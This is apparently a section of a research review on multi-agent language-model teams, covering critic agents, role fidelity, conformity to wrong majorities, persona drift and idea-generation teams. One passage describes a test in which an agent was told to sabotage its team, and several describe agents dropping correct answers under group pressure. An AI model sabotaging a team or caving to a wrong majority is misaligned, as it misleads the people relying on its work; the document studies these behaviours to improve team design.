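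The neutral prompt still had effects. In coding, Grok-3's teams exchanged the same mix of messages with the prompt as without it, but the prompt cut their research milestones by 27%. Perhaps the preference for efficiency over diplomacy made the agents stop early or say less. Claude's research score, however, rose by 22%. A designer who sees polite discussion in the transcripts and concludes that the persona did nothing could miss either a loss or a gain in performance.

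### One challenger among cooperative colleagues

Teams with a single challenger are more common than teams made up entirely of disagreeable agents. In a pilot, Keluskar and colleagues gave one agent the disagreeable prompt and the others none, and placed the challenger first, second or third in the team. The table gives the milestones completed.

| Model and task | No challenger | Challenger first | Challenger second | Challenger third |
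|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Average change | | −17% | −36% | −31% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that a disagreeable agent works best as a critic in the lead position, where it "can match or slightly exceed baseline". Their own figures don't support that claim about the baseline, since all 18 teams with a challenger did worse than the team without one. The closest was GPT-4o's, with 10.9 against 11.1 in coding. On average, one challenger in second or third place did about as much harm as making everyone disagreeable, which reduced the number of milestones by a third. This fits research on human teams, where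 the agreeableness of the least agreeable member was among the strong predictors of performance.

The advice to put the challenger first is based on four of the six rows, where that position did the least harm. If position made no difference, first place would still do the least harm in at least four of the six rows about 10% of the time. The pilot reports no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it leaves out Claude, the only model whose research teams coped well with the disagreeable prompt.

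Position also determined the agent's job. In the coding teams, the first agent wrote the initial program, the second revised it and the third optimised it. A challenger in first place therefore had no colleagues' work to criticise, unlike one in second or third place. So the coding results may only mean that a hostile agent does less damage before there is any work to attack. None of this tests a polite critic instructed to look for errors. Based on the pilot, it is better not to make any member disagreeable in this way.

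### Whether a critic stays critical

An agent assigned to challenge others is useful only if it keeps doing so. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) measured role fidelity in TRUST, a system in which three agents assess political statements. A critical advocate looks for evidence against the statement, a charitable one looks for its legitimate core, and a balanced one takes no side.

Dietrich used 30 statements in English and 30 in German, divided equally into three groups: economic and social policy, questions on which the research is split, and ideologically charged positions. One English statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the facts behind each statement five times, and Mistral Large merged the results into one report. Each advocate read that report and assessed every statement five times, producing 150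 texts per role in each language. Mistral Large then classified each text by its stance.

In the first test, in English, the critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) kept its role in 80% of texts, the balanced one (GPT-5.2) in 89% and the charitable one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) in only 10%. But the charitable advocate's prompt said that the fact-check always takes precedence, so in many cases its instructions required it to leave its role. Dietrich then wrote a new prompt that told it to look for a valid core even in statements that the fact-check contradicts, which raised its rate to 39%.

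The next table groups the results by the advocate's own rating of how factually sound the statement was, from −2 to +2. The charitable column comes from the new prompt, and the critical column from a separate test of that role.

| Factual score | Charitable role kept (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critical role kept (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no cases | 22 of 22 |
| −1 | 0 of 75 | 56 of 72 |
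| 0 | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
| +1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| +2 | no cases | 0 of 22 |

Dietrich argues that the critical role holds up better, because at a score of −1 the critic kept its role 78% of the time and the charitable advocate never did. He compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirmations can prove it. Comparing the roles at that score is unfair to the advocate, because −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which makes it easy to criticize and hard to defend. In the equivalent test for the critic, where the facts supported the statement, the critic also never kept its role (0 of 54 texts).

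Even this may overstate the power of facts. Each advocate gave its own factual scores, so an agent that had decided to defend a statement might also have scored it more highly. In a better test, Dietrich changed the facts supplied, replacing Gemini's fact-checks with ones from Perplexity, a search company. These listed about twice as many contradictions for the German statements. Claude then kept the charitable role in 33% of German texts instead of 48%. Its English results showed no clear change, and Mistral Large was unaffected in both languages, so the evidence that facts override roles is suggestive and depends on the model.

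The two models that played the charitable advocate also failed differently. By Dietrich's indices, 58 of Claude's 150 English texts were charitable, 35 were balanced and 57 were critical. Mistral Large produced 144 texts, of which 96 were charitable, 33 balanced and 15 critical. When Claude dropped the role, its texts were usually critical, whereas Mistral's were usually balanced. A team whose advocate turns critical might end up with two critics without anyone noticing. Some of Mistral's lead could be an artefact, though, since Mistral Large also classified the texts and may have been readier to label its own as charitable.

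It isn't obvious that an agent should keep its role. Dietrich treats every departure as a failure, which makes sense if the purpose is to represent each political viewpoint. A research team, however, needs a sceptic that gives way to strong evidence. In the invented blood pressure trial, a sceptic who still rejected the drug after five large and careful trials would be useless to the team despite its perfect role fidelity. The risk is that the sceptic also gives way to evidence that only looks strong. If the fact-check contains an error, all the advocates read it, and the critic drops its objections just when the team needs them. One remedy is to define the critic's role by what it must check, so that it can accept a claim after thorough examination without leaving its role.

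### Critics in working research systems

Research systems that use a standing critic mostly take this approach. *The Virtual Lab*, by Kyle Swanson and colleagues, describes a system of the same name in which an agent acting as principal investigator leads a critic and a team of specialists, such as a chemist and a computer scientist. The principal investigator chooses the specialists to suit the topic. The critic is included whatever the topic because the human researcher defines both it and the principal investigator at the start, according to the magazine Shaastra. Zou's *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists* describes meetings in which the specialists respond to an agenda, the critic comments, and the principal investigator draws the discussion together and asks further questions. This can go on for several rounds before a final summary.

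The Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies, tiny proteins that work like antibodies, to attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory experiments, two of them bound to the spike protein of recent variants. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, James Zou, one of the system's developers, calls the critic "quite essential" and says it reduced hallucinations (statements a model makes up). The nanobody results can't confirm his claims, because the specialists, the protein-modelling software and the human researchers also contributed to them.

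Zou has also compared results with and without a critic. Nature reported in 2025 that adding a critic to a conversation run on GPT-4o raised scores on graduate-level science tests by a couple of percentage points and improved the answers to some practical problems, such as planning radiotherapy. This comparison is more useful than a developer's impression, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scepticism. A neutral colleague asked to check the working might have helped just as much, and so might a vote among a few additional independent answers.

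Google's Co-Scientist gives criticism a much larger share of the work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Reflection agent that plays the part of a peer reviewer for the system's hypotheses. It has several kinds of review:

1. An initial review, without any tools, quickly discards hypotheses that look flawed or unoriginal.
2. A full review of the survivors uses web searches to check their correctness, quality and novelty.
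3. A deep verification review breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, breaks those down again, and checks each piece separately.
4. An observation review asks whether the hypothesis explains existing experimental results better than current theories do.
5. A simulation review goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for points at which it could fail.
6. A recurrent review adapts the full review to problems that have kept coming up in earlier rounds.

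These instructions hardly mention a temperament. They specify what the agent must look at, which is what the phrase "skeptical of consensus" leaves out.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the Reflection agent with and without its search tool on ideas that scientists had already published, which should have scored low for novelty. The agent rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with it. Search also raised its average score for the correctness of these ideas, which were known to be right, from 7.4 to 8.46. Search therefore made the critic rightly harsher about novelty and more generous about correctness, which no general instruction to be more sceptical could achieve. The comparison shows how much a critic gains from information, but not how Co-Scientist would perform without a critic.

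### Wrong objections and shared mistakes

A critic can do harm by rejecting good work, and the Co-Scientist tests give some idea of how often this might happen. Gottweis and colleagues had the Reflection agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, review answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report the area under the curve, the probability that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer gives 1. The agent reached 0.643 without search and 0.651 with it.

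Suppose the critic's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At 0.65, a threshold strict enough to reject half of the wrong answers would also reject about 29% of the right ones. If 60 out of 100 answers were right, the critic would reject 20 wrong answers and 18 right ones, raising the share of right answers from 60% to 68%.

That is a good trade for a system that can generate a thousand hypotheses overnight, since losing some good ones does little harm, but it would be a bad one for a team that has to judge a single claim, such as whether the blood pressure pill works. Newer models are presumably better reviewers than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the figure would be higher for them, but the calculation is the same.

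Co-Scientist's design limits the damage a critic can do at some stages but not others. If deep verification finds a false assumption, the Reflection agent has to decide whether the hypothesis depends on it, so a valid objection to a detail doesn't necessarily rule out the whole idea. When another agent rewrites a hypothesis in response to criticism, the original stays in the competition, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. The initial review is a weak point because the full review can catch flaws it misses but can't recover good hypotheses it discards. It is also the only stage that Gottweis and colleagues describe as working without tools, and in their test the Reflection agent undervalued correct ideas when it worked without them.

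A separate agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. In the paper's example, if 90% of reviews mention that a drug may not reach the brain, this feedback ensures that all later reviews cover the point. The feedback raised the reviews' area under the curve from 0.521 to 0.597 on one dataset, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA. It could also spread a mistaken objection through the whole system. Gottweis and colleagues have the agent that generates hypotheses use the feedback selectively so that it doesn't fit its ideas too closely to the reviewers' complaints.

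All of Co-Scientist's agents in the published study ran on Gemini 2.0, so the critic had learned from the same data as the author. Suppose an author makes 30 mistakes in 100 claims, 10 through carelessness and 20 because its model learned something false. A critic on the same model that catches 70% of the careless mistakes and none of the others will find 7 of the 30. A critic on a different model that learned only half of the same errors could catch 70% of the other 20 mistakes, or 14. Making the first critic more sceptical would not close this gap, because it learned the same errors as the author. It would be more likely to raise objections to the 70 correct claims.

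Access to outside evidence can make up for some of this, since a critic that reads a contradicting paper may correct a false belief it shares with the author. The current version of Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses, and its agents can consult the web and specialised databases of chemicals and proteins.

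## How agent teams drift into agreement

Dietrich's critical advocate dropped its role when the facts went against it, which is often what a designer would want. But agents can also lose their assigned differences during conversation for worse reasons. They may conform to a majority, defer to whichever answer came first, or gradually drift from their personas.

Conformity means switching to the group's answer because others hold it, regardless of the evidence. Suppose five agents discuss a trial of a blood pressure drug, and the sceptic writes, "Fifty patients on the drug dropped out, so I don't accept the result." The other four each reply, "The drug works," and none of them mentions the dropouts. The sceptic then writes, "I agree, the drug works."

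Agents can defer to the first answer even when only one of them has given it. The enthusiast opens with, "The drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points." The methodologist replies, "Yes, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2." The sceptic adds, "Good, though I'd call the effect modest." Both have improved the enthusiast's draft without looking at the dropouts. If the sceptic had gone first, the team might have refined an estimate of 2.4 points instead.

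A persona can also fade when nobody disagrees. For example, a sceptic writes in its first message, "Before anything else, I want to know why fifty people left." The team then spends forty messages on the layout of a table. When a colleague proposes recommending the drug, the sceptic praises the idea and offers to draft the announcement, without mentioning the fifty people.

All three transcripts end in agreement, so to find the cause, a designer has to vary how many colleagues hold an answer, what order they write in, or how long the conversation lasts.

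### How often a wrong majority wins

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported an experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the accomplices in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one of many papers that repeat the experiment with language models.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that other models had chosen a different answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to the group's wrong one. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions without answer options.

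| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| The same, each stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. But of the right answers that models kept when one peer was wrong, they still abandoned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers were wrong.

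Wrong answers alone misled the models almost as much as wrong answers with a reason attached. But these were one-line reasons for wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to a good argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a similar comparison in debates, where agents see either their colleagues' answers alone or the answers with the reasoning behind them.

More accurate models conformed less (correlation −0.64 on MMLU), but bigger models did not. The pattern was stronger across MMLU's 57 subjects, with models conforming most in the subjects where they were least accurate (−0.92). A research team works mostly on questions nobody knows the answer to, so it may be especially prone to conformity.

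The correct dissenter in the table helped, but a mistaken one barely did. Hussain and Nielbo tested a prompting method called Devil's Advocate, which adds a second wrong answer alongside the group's. With it, models kept only 1.5 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU, a change that could be due to chance. In the hidden profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, mistaken dissenters seemed to help because they prolonged the discussion, but the models in Hussain and Nielbo's test didn't discuss their answers.

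Current frontier models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between its favourite word and another, first alone and then after reading that up to ten participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

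When the model had sometimes used the other word itself, ten participants raised how often it chose that word by 49 percentage points on average, and a single participant raised it by 22 points. Words that the model had never used gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite, and nothing if they were far from it. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. The effect varied a lot between models. For words they had used themselves, the shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

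A sentence can have several acceptable endings, so these shifts are not errors. They suggest that a majority is unlikely to persuade a good model to accept nonsense but can easily move it from one plausible reading to another. The blood pressure claim also has more than one plausible reading, since a difference of 2.4 points could be taken as supporting it or not.

### Groups of up to a thousand agents

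Conformity can produce complete agreement on a question nobody has evidence about. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, assigned each agent one of two arbitrary opinions at random. At each step they picked one agent, showed it everyone else's opinion, and asked which opinion it supported. They stopped once each agent had answered ten times on average. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

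In groups of 50, agents on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, one formula fitted the results. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the next agent picks the first opinion with probability

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. With β = 3, the next agent picks that opinion with probability 77%. Once 77% of the group hold it, the probability rises to 96%, and the group is soon close to unanimous. With β = 0.5, an agent facing the same 60% majority joins it only 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

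Complete agreement requires a stronger pull, with β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

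De Marzo and colleagues conclude that more capable models can agree in larger groups. The trend is plausible but loose, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but could agree only in much smaller groups. All these models are far less capable than those of December 2026.

Agreeing on an arbitrary choice is harmless and often useful. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), reports that interaction can also lead a group away from the opinion its members naturally favour. This happened only with some models and some pairs of opinions.

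*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how a group's biases depend on the number of agents in it. According to City St George's, Flint's university, Llama agents individually preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The size at which a group's choice became predictable ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. A designer who has tested a team of three therefore can't assume a team of ten will lean the same way.

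### Teams with an expert

Agreement does the most harm when one member knows much more than the rest. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon. The score was the sum of how many places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking, so lower was better. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and in the main test, one agent in each team had information on how useful each item was.

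The expert working alone had an average error of 15, compared with 25 for the team. The team's error was still 25 when everyone was told who the expert was, even though the prompt instructed them to adopt the expert's ranking and not to average. When all four members had the expert's information, the error was 16, so most of the loss came from mixing an expert with non-experts rather than from the discussion itself.

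The transcripts suggest how this happened. In one, the expert explained why a portable heating unit should stay low in the ranking, and a colleague proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such responses. On the Moon task, teams whose non-experts compromised more had larger losses (correlation 0.55), and teams whose non-experts deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44). A second task gave similar results, and a third showed the same tendency, but not significantly. These correlations can't prove that compromise caused the losses, but they fit the other evidence well.

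Averaging works well when members are about equally reliable and make different mistakes, but badly when several members share one mistake. Suppose the expert ranks an item correctly and every non-expert puts it eight places too low. The average is then 4 places off in a team of two, 6 in a team of four and 7 in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of these three sizes and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three ranking tasks (correlations from 0.32 to 0.59). If the non-experts' mistakes had been independent, a larger team's average should have improved. The non-experts probably shared their mistakes, since they ran on the same one or two models.

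Compromising may also protect a team against sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team fail. Performance hardly changed, perhaps because a single member has little influence on a compromise. But they ran only three trials per condition, and the worst possible ranking is easy to recognise as wrong. Since models are much more likely to conform to plausible answers, a saboteur with a subtly wrong ranking might do more damage.

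A mixed team treats a sceptic the same way it treats the expert and the saboteur. If the other agents compromise on every objection, they will give too little weight to sound objections and too much to bad ones.

### Whether stronger models defer to the best member

Pappu and colleagues also built teams from four different models, some as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested each team on 100 questions per benchmark. The benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

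| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Best single model | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

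The 6.3% to 41.1% shortfall in the paper's summary is for teams that did not know who their expert was, although the summary says they did. The summary also describes it as the gap between a team and its best member, but it is measured against the last column of the table. A team could match that column only by picking out the right answer whenever any member had it, including by luck. The best single model is a fairer comparison. Teams without a named expert came within two points of it on four benchmarks and trailed it by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

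Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But for each question, the experimenters used the answer key, which a real team would not have, to choose an expert that had answered correctly.

Discussion also beat a vote on every benchmark, by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In that team, GPT-5 scored 29% and the other three members scored 15% or less, so the weaker models could easily outvote it. The discussion must have persuaded some of them to adopt its answers. Discussion required at least six times as many messages as the vote, but extra votes from the same weak models would probably not have closed the gap. Choi and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate over voting, but their debaters were copies of one model, so none was stronger than the others.

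### Facts that only one agent holds

Discussion should be most useful when each member knows something the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks in which every agent receives the shared facts and a private clue. They adapted some tasks from experiments on people, wrote others and generated the rest automatically.

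*Consilience* (2026) summarises results from groups of agents running on 15 models from four families. Between them, the agents had all the facts they needed, but they often failed to combine those facts and agreed on a wrong answer. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling facts, so a designer can't assume that a stronger model will solve the problem.

Telling agents who knows what may help. In a hidden-profile task about a student election, Pappu and colleagues gave each agent private information about one candidate. The team's error was 66% above that of a single agent with all the information. When the agents learned which colleague knew about which candidate, the excess fell to 17%. The same hint hardly helped on the Moon task, perhaps because each agent had information on several of the 15 items.

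Agents may also fail to pool facts because they describe them badly, even if nobody conforms. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), agents running on GPT-4.1-mini built structures from virtual blocks. An agent working alone with every view of the target had 92% of the blocks in place at the end. When three others had to tell the builder what to do, 40% were in place, even though all four could see every view. The comparison overstates the harm from communicating, because the lone builder also received suggestions of legal moves based on the target.

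### Personas that fade

The standard evidence that personas fade comes from a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports their suggestion that the model pays less attention to the persona prompt as the conversation grows and the prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads.

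*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models kept to their assigned personas steadily less over long dialogues. The dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the prompt. They also became worse at following role-specific instructions, by about as much in conversations about the persona as in conversations about a task.

Recent models also drift during long working sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined how well 23 frontier models kept to their default assistant persona over long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, in which a system condenses the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably restore the persona. An assigned temperament might fade faster or slower than a default persona, so these results suggest only that an agent told to be sceptical may not stay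 sceptical throughout a week-long project.

Telling agents to argue may not keep them in character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions encouraging debate made agents' personas less stable. A more obvious remedy is to remind agents of their personas regularly. Miao and colleagues told their data analysts to recall their assigned perspective before each of ten rounds, and this may be one reason why belief had such a strong effect in their experiment.

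However, agents can agree without losing their personas. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), agents with distinct personas and incentives debated a range of topics and consistently reached a semantic agreement above 0.88. Their personas still produced stable differences on psychological measures, with "Evidence-Driven Analysts", for example, reporting more cognitive effort. A sceptical agent may therefore still sound sceptical after it has stopped disagreeing. The score may overstate how far the agents agreed, though, because two texts on the same subject can have high semantic agreement even when they reach opposite conclusions.

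### What the remedies gain and cost

Early agreement is easiest to prevent before anyone has seen a colleague's answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied discussions among three Llama 3 agents with different expert personas. They noticed that the agents often polished the first agent's answer instead of drawing on their own expertise. Agents with access to the discussion were also less willing to question its result, by 60% on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

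One group of researchers tried several remedies for this drift on StrategyQA. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different one on four small models and six benchmarks. After each round, a separate agent picks out the messages that differ most from one another and from the majority, and the system passes on only those.

| Remedy | Source | Change in accuracy from ordinary discussion | Main cost |
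|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent drafts an answer alone first | Kaesberg and colleagues | +3.3 points | No agent can build on another's first answer |
| Agents draft alone, then see only the previous round's solutions | Kaesberg and colleagues | +7.4 points | No back-and-forth, and the team has to vote |
| A prompt tells agents to be critical | Kaesberg and colleagues | +1.1 points | Results vary with the voting rule |
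| Only the most different messages go forward | Nguyen and colleagues | +2.1 to +9.7 points, depending on the model | A filtering step, and about 9% more time |
| Agents vote without any discussion | Nguyen and colleagues | −2.9 to +7.1 points, depending on the model | No corrections and no pooling of facts |

Independent drafts give the most improvement for the extra work, because the agents would have had to write a first message anyway. The size of the gain is a little uncertain, since Kaesberg and colleagues report 3.3 points but their mean accuracies of 58.3% and 62.8% differ by 4.5. The critical prompt, the closest of these remedies to a sceptical temperament, helped less than changing what each agent could read.

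Limiting rounds also saves money. When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents talk for one to ten rounds before voting, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth.

The filter reduced the number of messages by up to 32%, mostly in larger teams. Debate with the filter also beat a vote without discussion by 1.1 to 5.9 points, but the comparison favours debate because the vote used four answers, while the debate used those four and up to two further rounds, and Nguyen and colleagues report whichever round scored best. Filtering for disagreement also carries a risk. If three agents are right and one is wrong, the three may see only the wrong answer, although the system tells them what the majority chose.

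Instructions to resist the group can also make models reject correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a correct answer from a unanimous group. On MMLU, a method called Reflection helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer of the group's correct ones. Every prompt that significantly improved how often models kept their right answers reduced how often they accepted correct ones from the group.

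Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the group is right. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a particular agent is right and the other four are wrong is 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.6%. The chance that the agent is wrong and the other four are right is 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 7.2%, more than twelve times as high. A lone dissenter in this team should usually give in. The case for resisting is much stronger when the other four share a misconception or have copied the first answer, because their agreement is then little more evidence than a single opinion.

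Working through the problem before answering was the only remedy that improved both measures. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted correct answers from the group 9.6 points more often. The remedy made no clear difference in subjects that rely on memory. It also allowed models up to 2,048 tokens, while the other methods required an immediate answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would help similarly, but they have not tested this.

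Voting without discussion gives agents no opportunity to conform, and it takes little compute. It suits clones that have all read the same material, since they have few facts to exchange and no expert to follow. It is a poor choice for a team whose members know different things, as in the hidden profile about the teaching job.

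## Teams that propose research ideas

Mixed teams might be more useful for proposing research than for answering exam questions, because a team can keep every good idea but has to settle on one answer. Variety helps with an exam question only if it makes the team more likely to choose the right answer. If a sceptic wants to repeat the blood pressure trial with fewer dropouts and an enthusiast wants to test the pill on stroke patients, a laboratory can do both. But nobody knows which ideas are good until someone has tried them, and most studies of AI teams don't test the ideas the teams propose.

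### Mixing disciplines and seniority

*Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025) compared several kinds of team on 20 machine learning topics. Each kind wrote 50 proposals per topic. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and could search the literature. They talked for four rounds, then one of them wrote the proposal in a fifth. Two other models scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The table shows the overall scores.

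| Who wrote the proposal | Scored by Qwen3-32B | Scored by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three agents without special roles | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| A senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year PhD student | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| Three first-year PhD students | 7.73 | 7.56 |

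Chen and colleagues conclude that cognitive diversity improves quality only in teams with senior expertise, since the three students did no better than one agent. The experiment can't establish this because the students were all alike as well as junior, and no team combined students from different disciplines. Every agent also had the same model's knowledge, and the students were only told to act as if they knew less. The teams differed in seniority and discipline, neither of which is a temperament.

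The mixed teams are best compared with the team of three agents without special roles. The interdisciplinary team scored 0.31 points higher than that team with one judge and 0.13 higher with the other. Giving three agents without roles eight rounds of discussion instead of five raised their score from o1-mini to 8.09, the same as both mixed teams.

### What the prompts asked for

The wording of the prompts could explain much of the remaining difference. The lone agent had to write a proposal that showed the "natural limitations of individual reflection" and acknowledge those limitations in every section. The students were described in their prompt as having "LIMITED KNOWLEDGE" and were not supposed to write beyond their experience. The interdisciplinary team's writer had to show how the three fields combined and devise a method that no member could have thought of alone.

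The judges then scored the proposals on qualities including novelty, strategic vision and "integration depth", or how well a proposal combines different ideas. With Qwen3-32B as judge, the interdisciplinary team's biggest gain over the lone agent was in integration depth (1.57 points) and its smallest was in workability (0.34). The scores therefore partly measure how well the agents followed their instructions.

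A well-integrated proposal may be no more likely to be true. Suppose one proposal claims that the blood pressure pill relaxes the arteries directly. Another claims that it changes the gut bacteria, which calm the immune system, and that this relaxes the arteries. The second may seem deeper because it connects three fields, but all three of its links have to be true. If each link in either proposal has an independent 60% chance of being true, the first proposal has a 60% chance and the second has 22%. Judging the second more likely would be similar to the mistake people make when they think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

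The human ratings are inconclusive. Two graduate students did the evaluation, and they scored only the lone agent's proposals on the full set of criteria. They also compared 40 pairs of proposals without knowing which came from a team, and preferred the team's in 87.5% of cases. This matches the models' preference, but the proposals compared with the teams' had been made narrow on purpose.

### Critics, revisions and personas

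Ueda, Hirota and colleagues tested smaller changes to the procedure in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (SIGDIAL 2025). In their basic cycle, GPT-4o-mini proposed ideas, criticised them and revised them. The researchers varied the number of critics working in parallel, the number of cycles, and whether the critic or the proposer had a persona such as "Physics-AI" or "Psychology-AI". Each design produced 700 ideas across seven topics.

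The researchers measured variety by counting the ideas left after removing near-duplicates. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 choose between proposals from the basic cycle and proposals from another design, then calculated the other design's share of the ten highest-ranked proposals. A share of 50% means the two did equally well.

| Design | Ideas left after removing near-duplicates | Share of the top ten |
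|---|---|---|
| Proposal without criticism | 69% | not tested |
| Basic cycle | 77% | baseline |
| Three parallel critics | 80% | 41% |
| Three cycles | 85% | 52% |
| Critic with a persona | 76% | 55% |
| Proposer with a persona | 81% | 45% |

The ideas were more varied when the proposer had a persona and slightly more appealing to GPT-4 when the critic had one. The second effect could easily be chance, because if each topic contributed its own top ten, the 55% that GPT-4 preferred would be only 38 or 39 of 70 proposals. Repeating the cycle without a persona added more variety than either persona, although it also took more computation. Adding parallel critics never raised the share GPT-4 preferred above 50%, even among the top 20 or 40 proposals. Ueda and colleagues also say that more diverse critics made the proposals more feasible, but they measured only GPT-4's preferences.

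*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) tests the effect of mixing personas more directly, by comparing GPT-4.1 teams whose members had different personas, the same persona or none.

| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Overall creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Same persona | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |
| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |

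The differences in overall creativity were not significant (p = 0.124). Personas made the ideas less novel and more useful, whether or not the members' personas differed. A designer who wants more practical ideas might get them by giving every agent the same persona.

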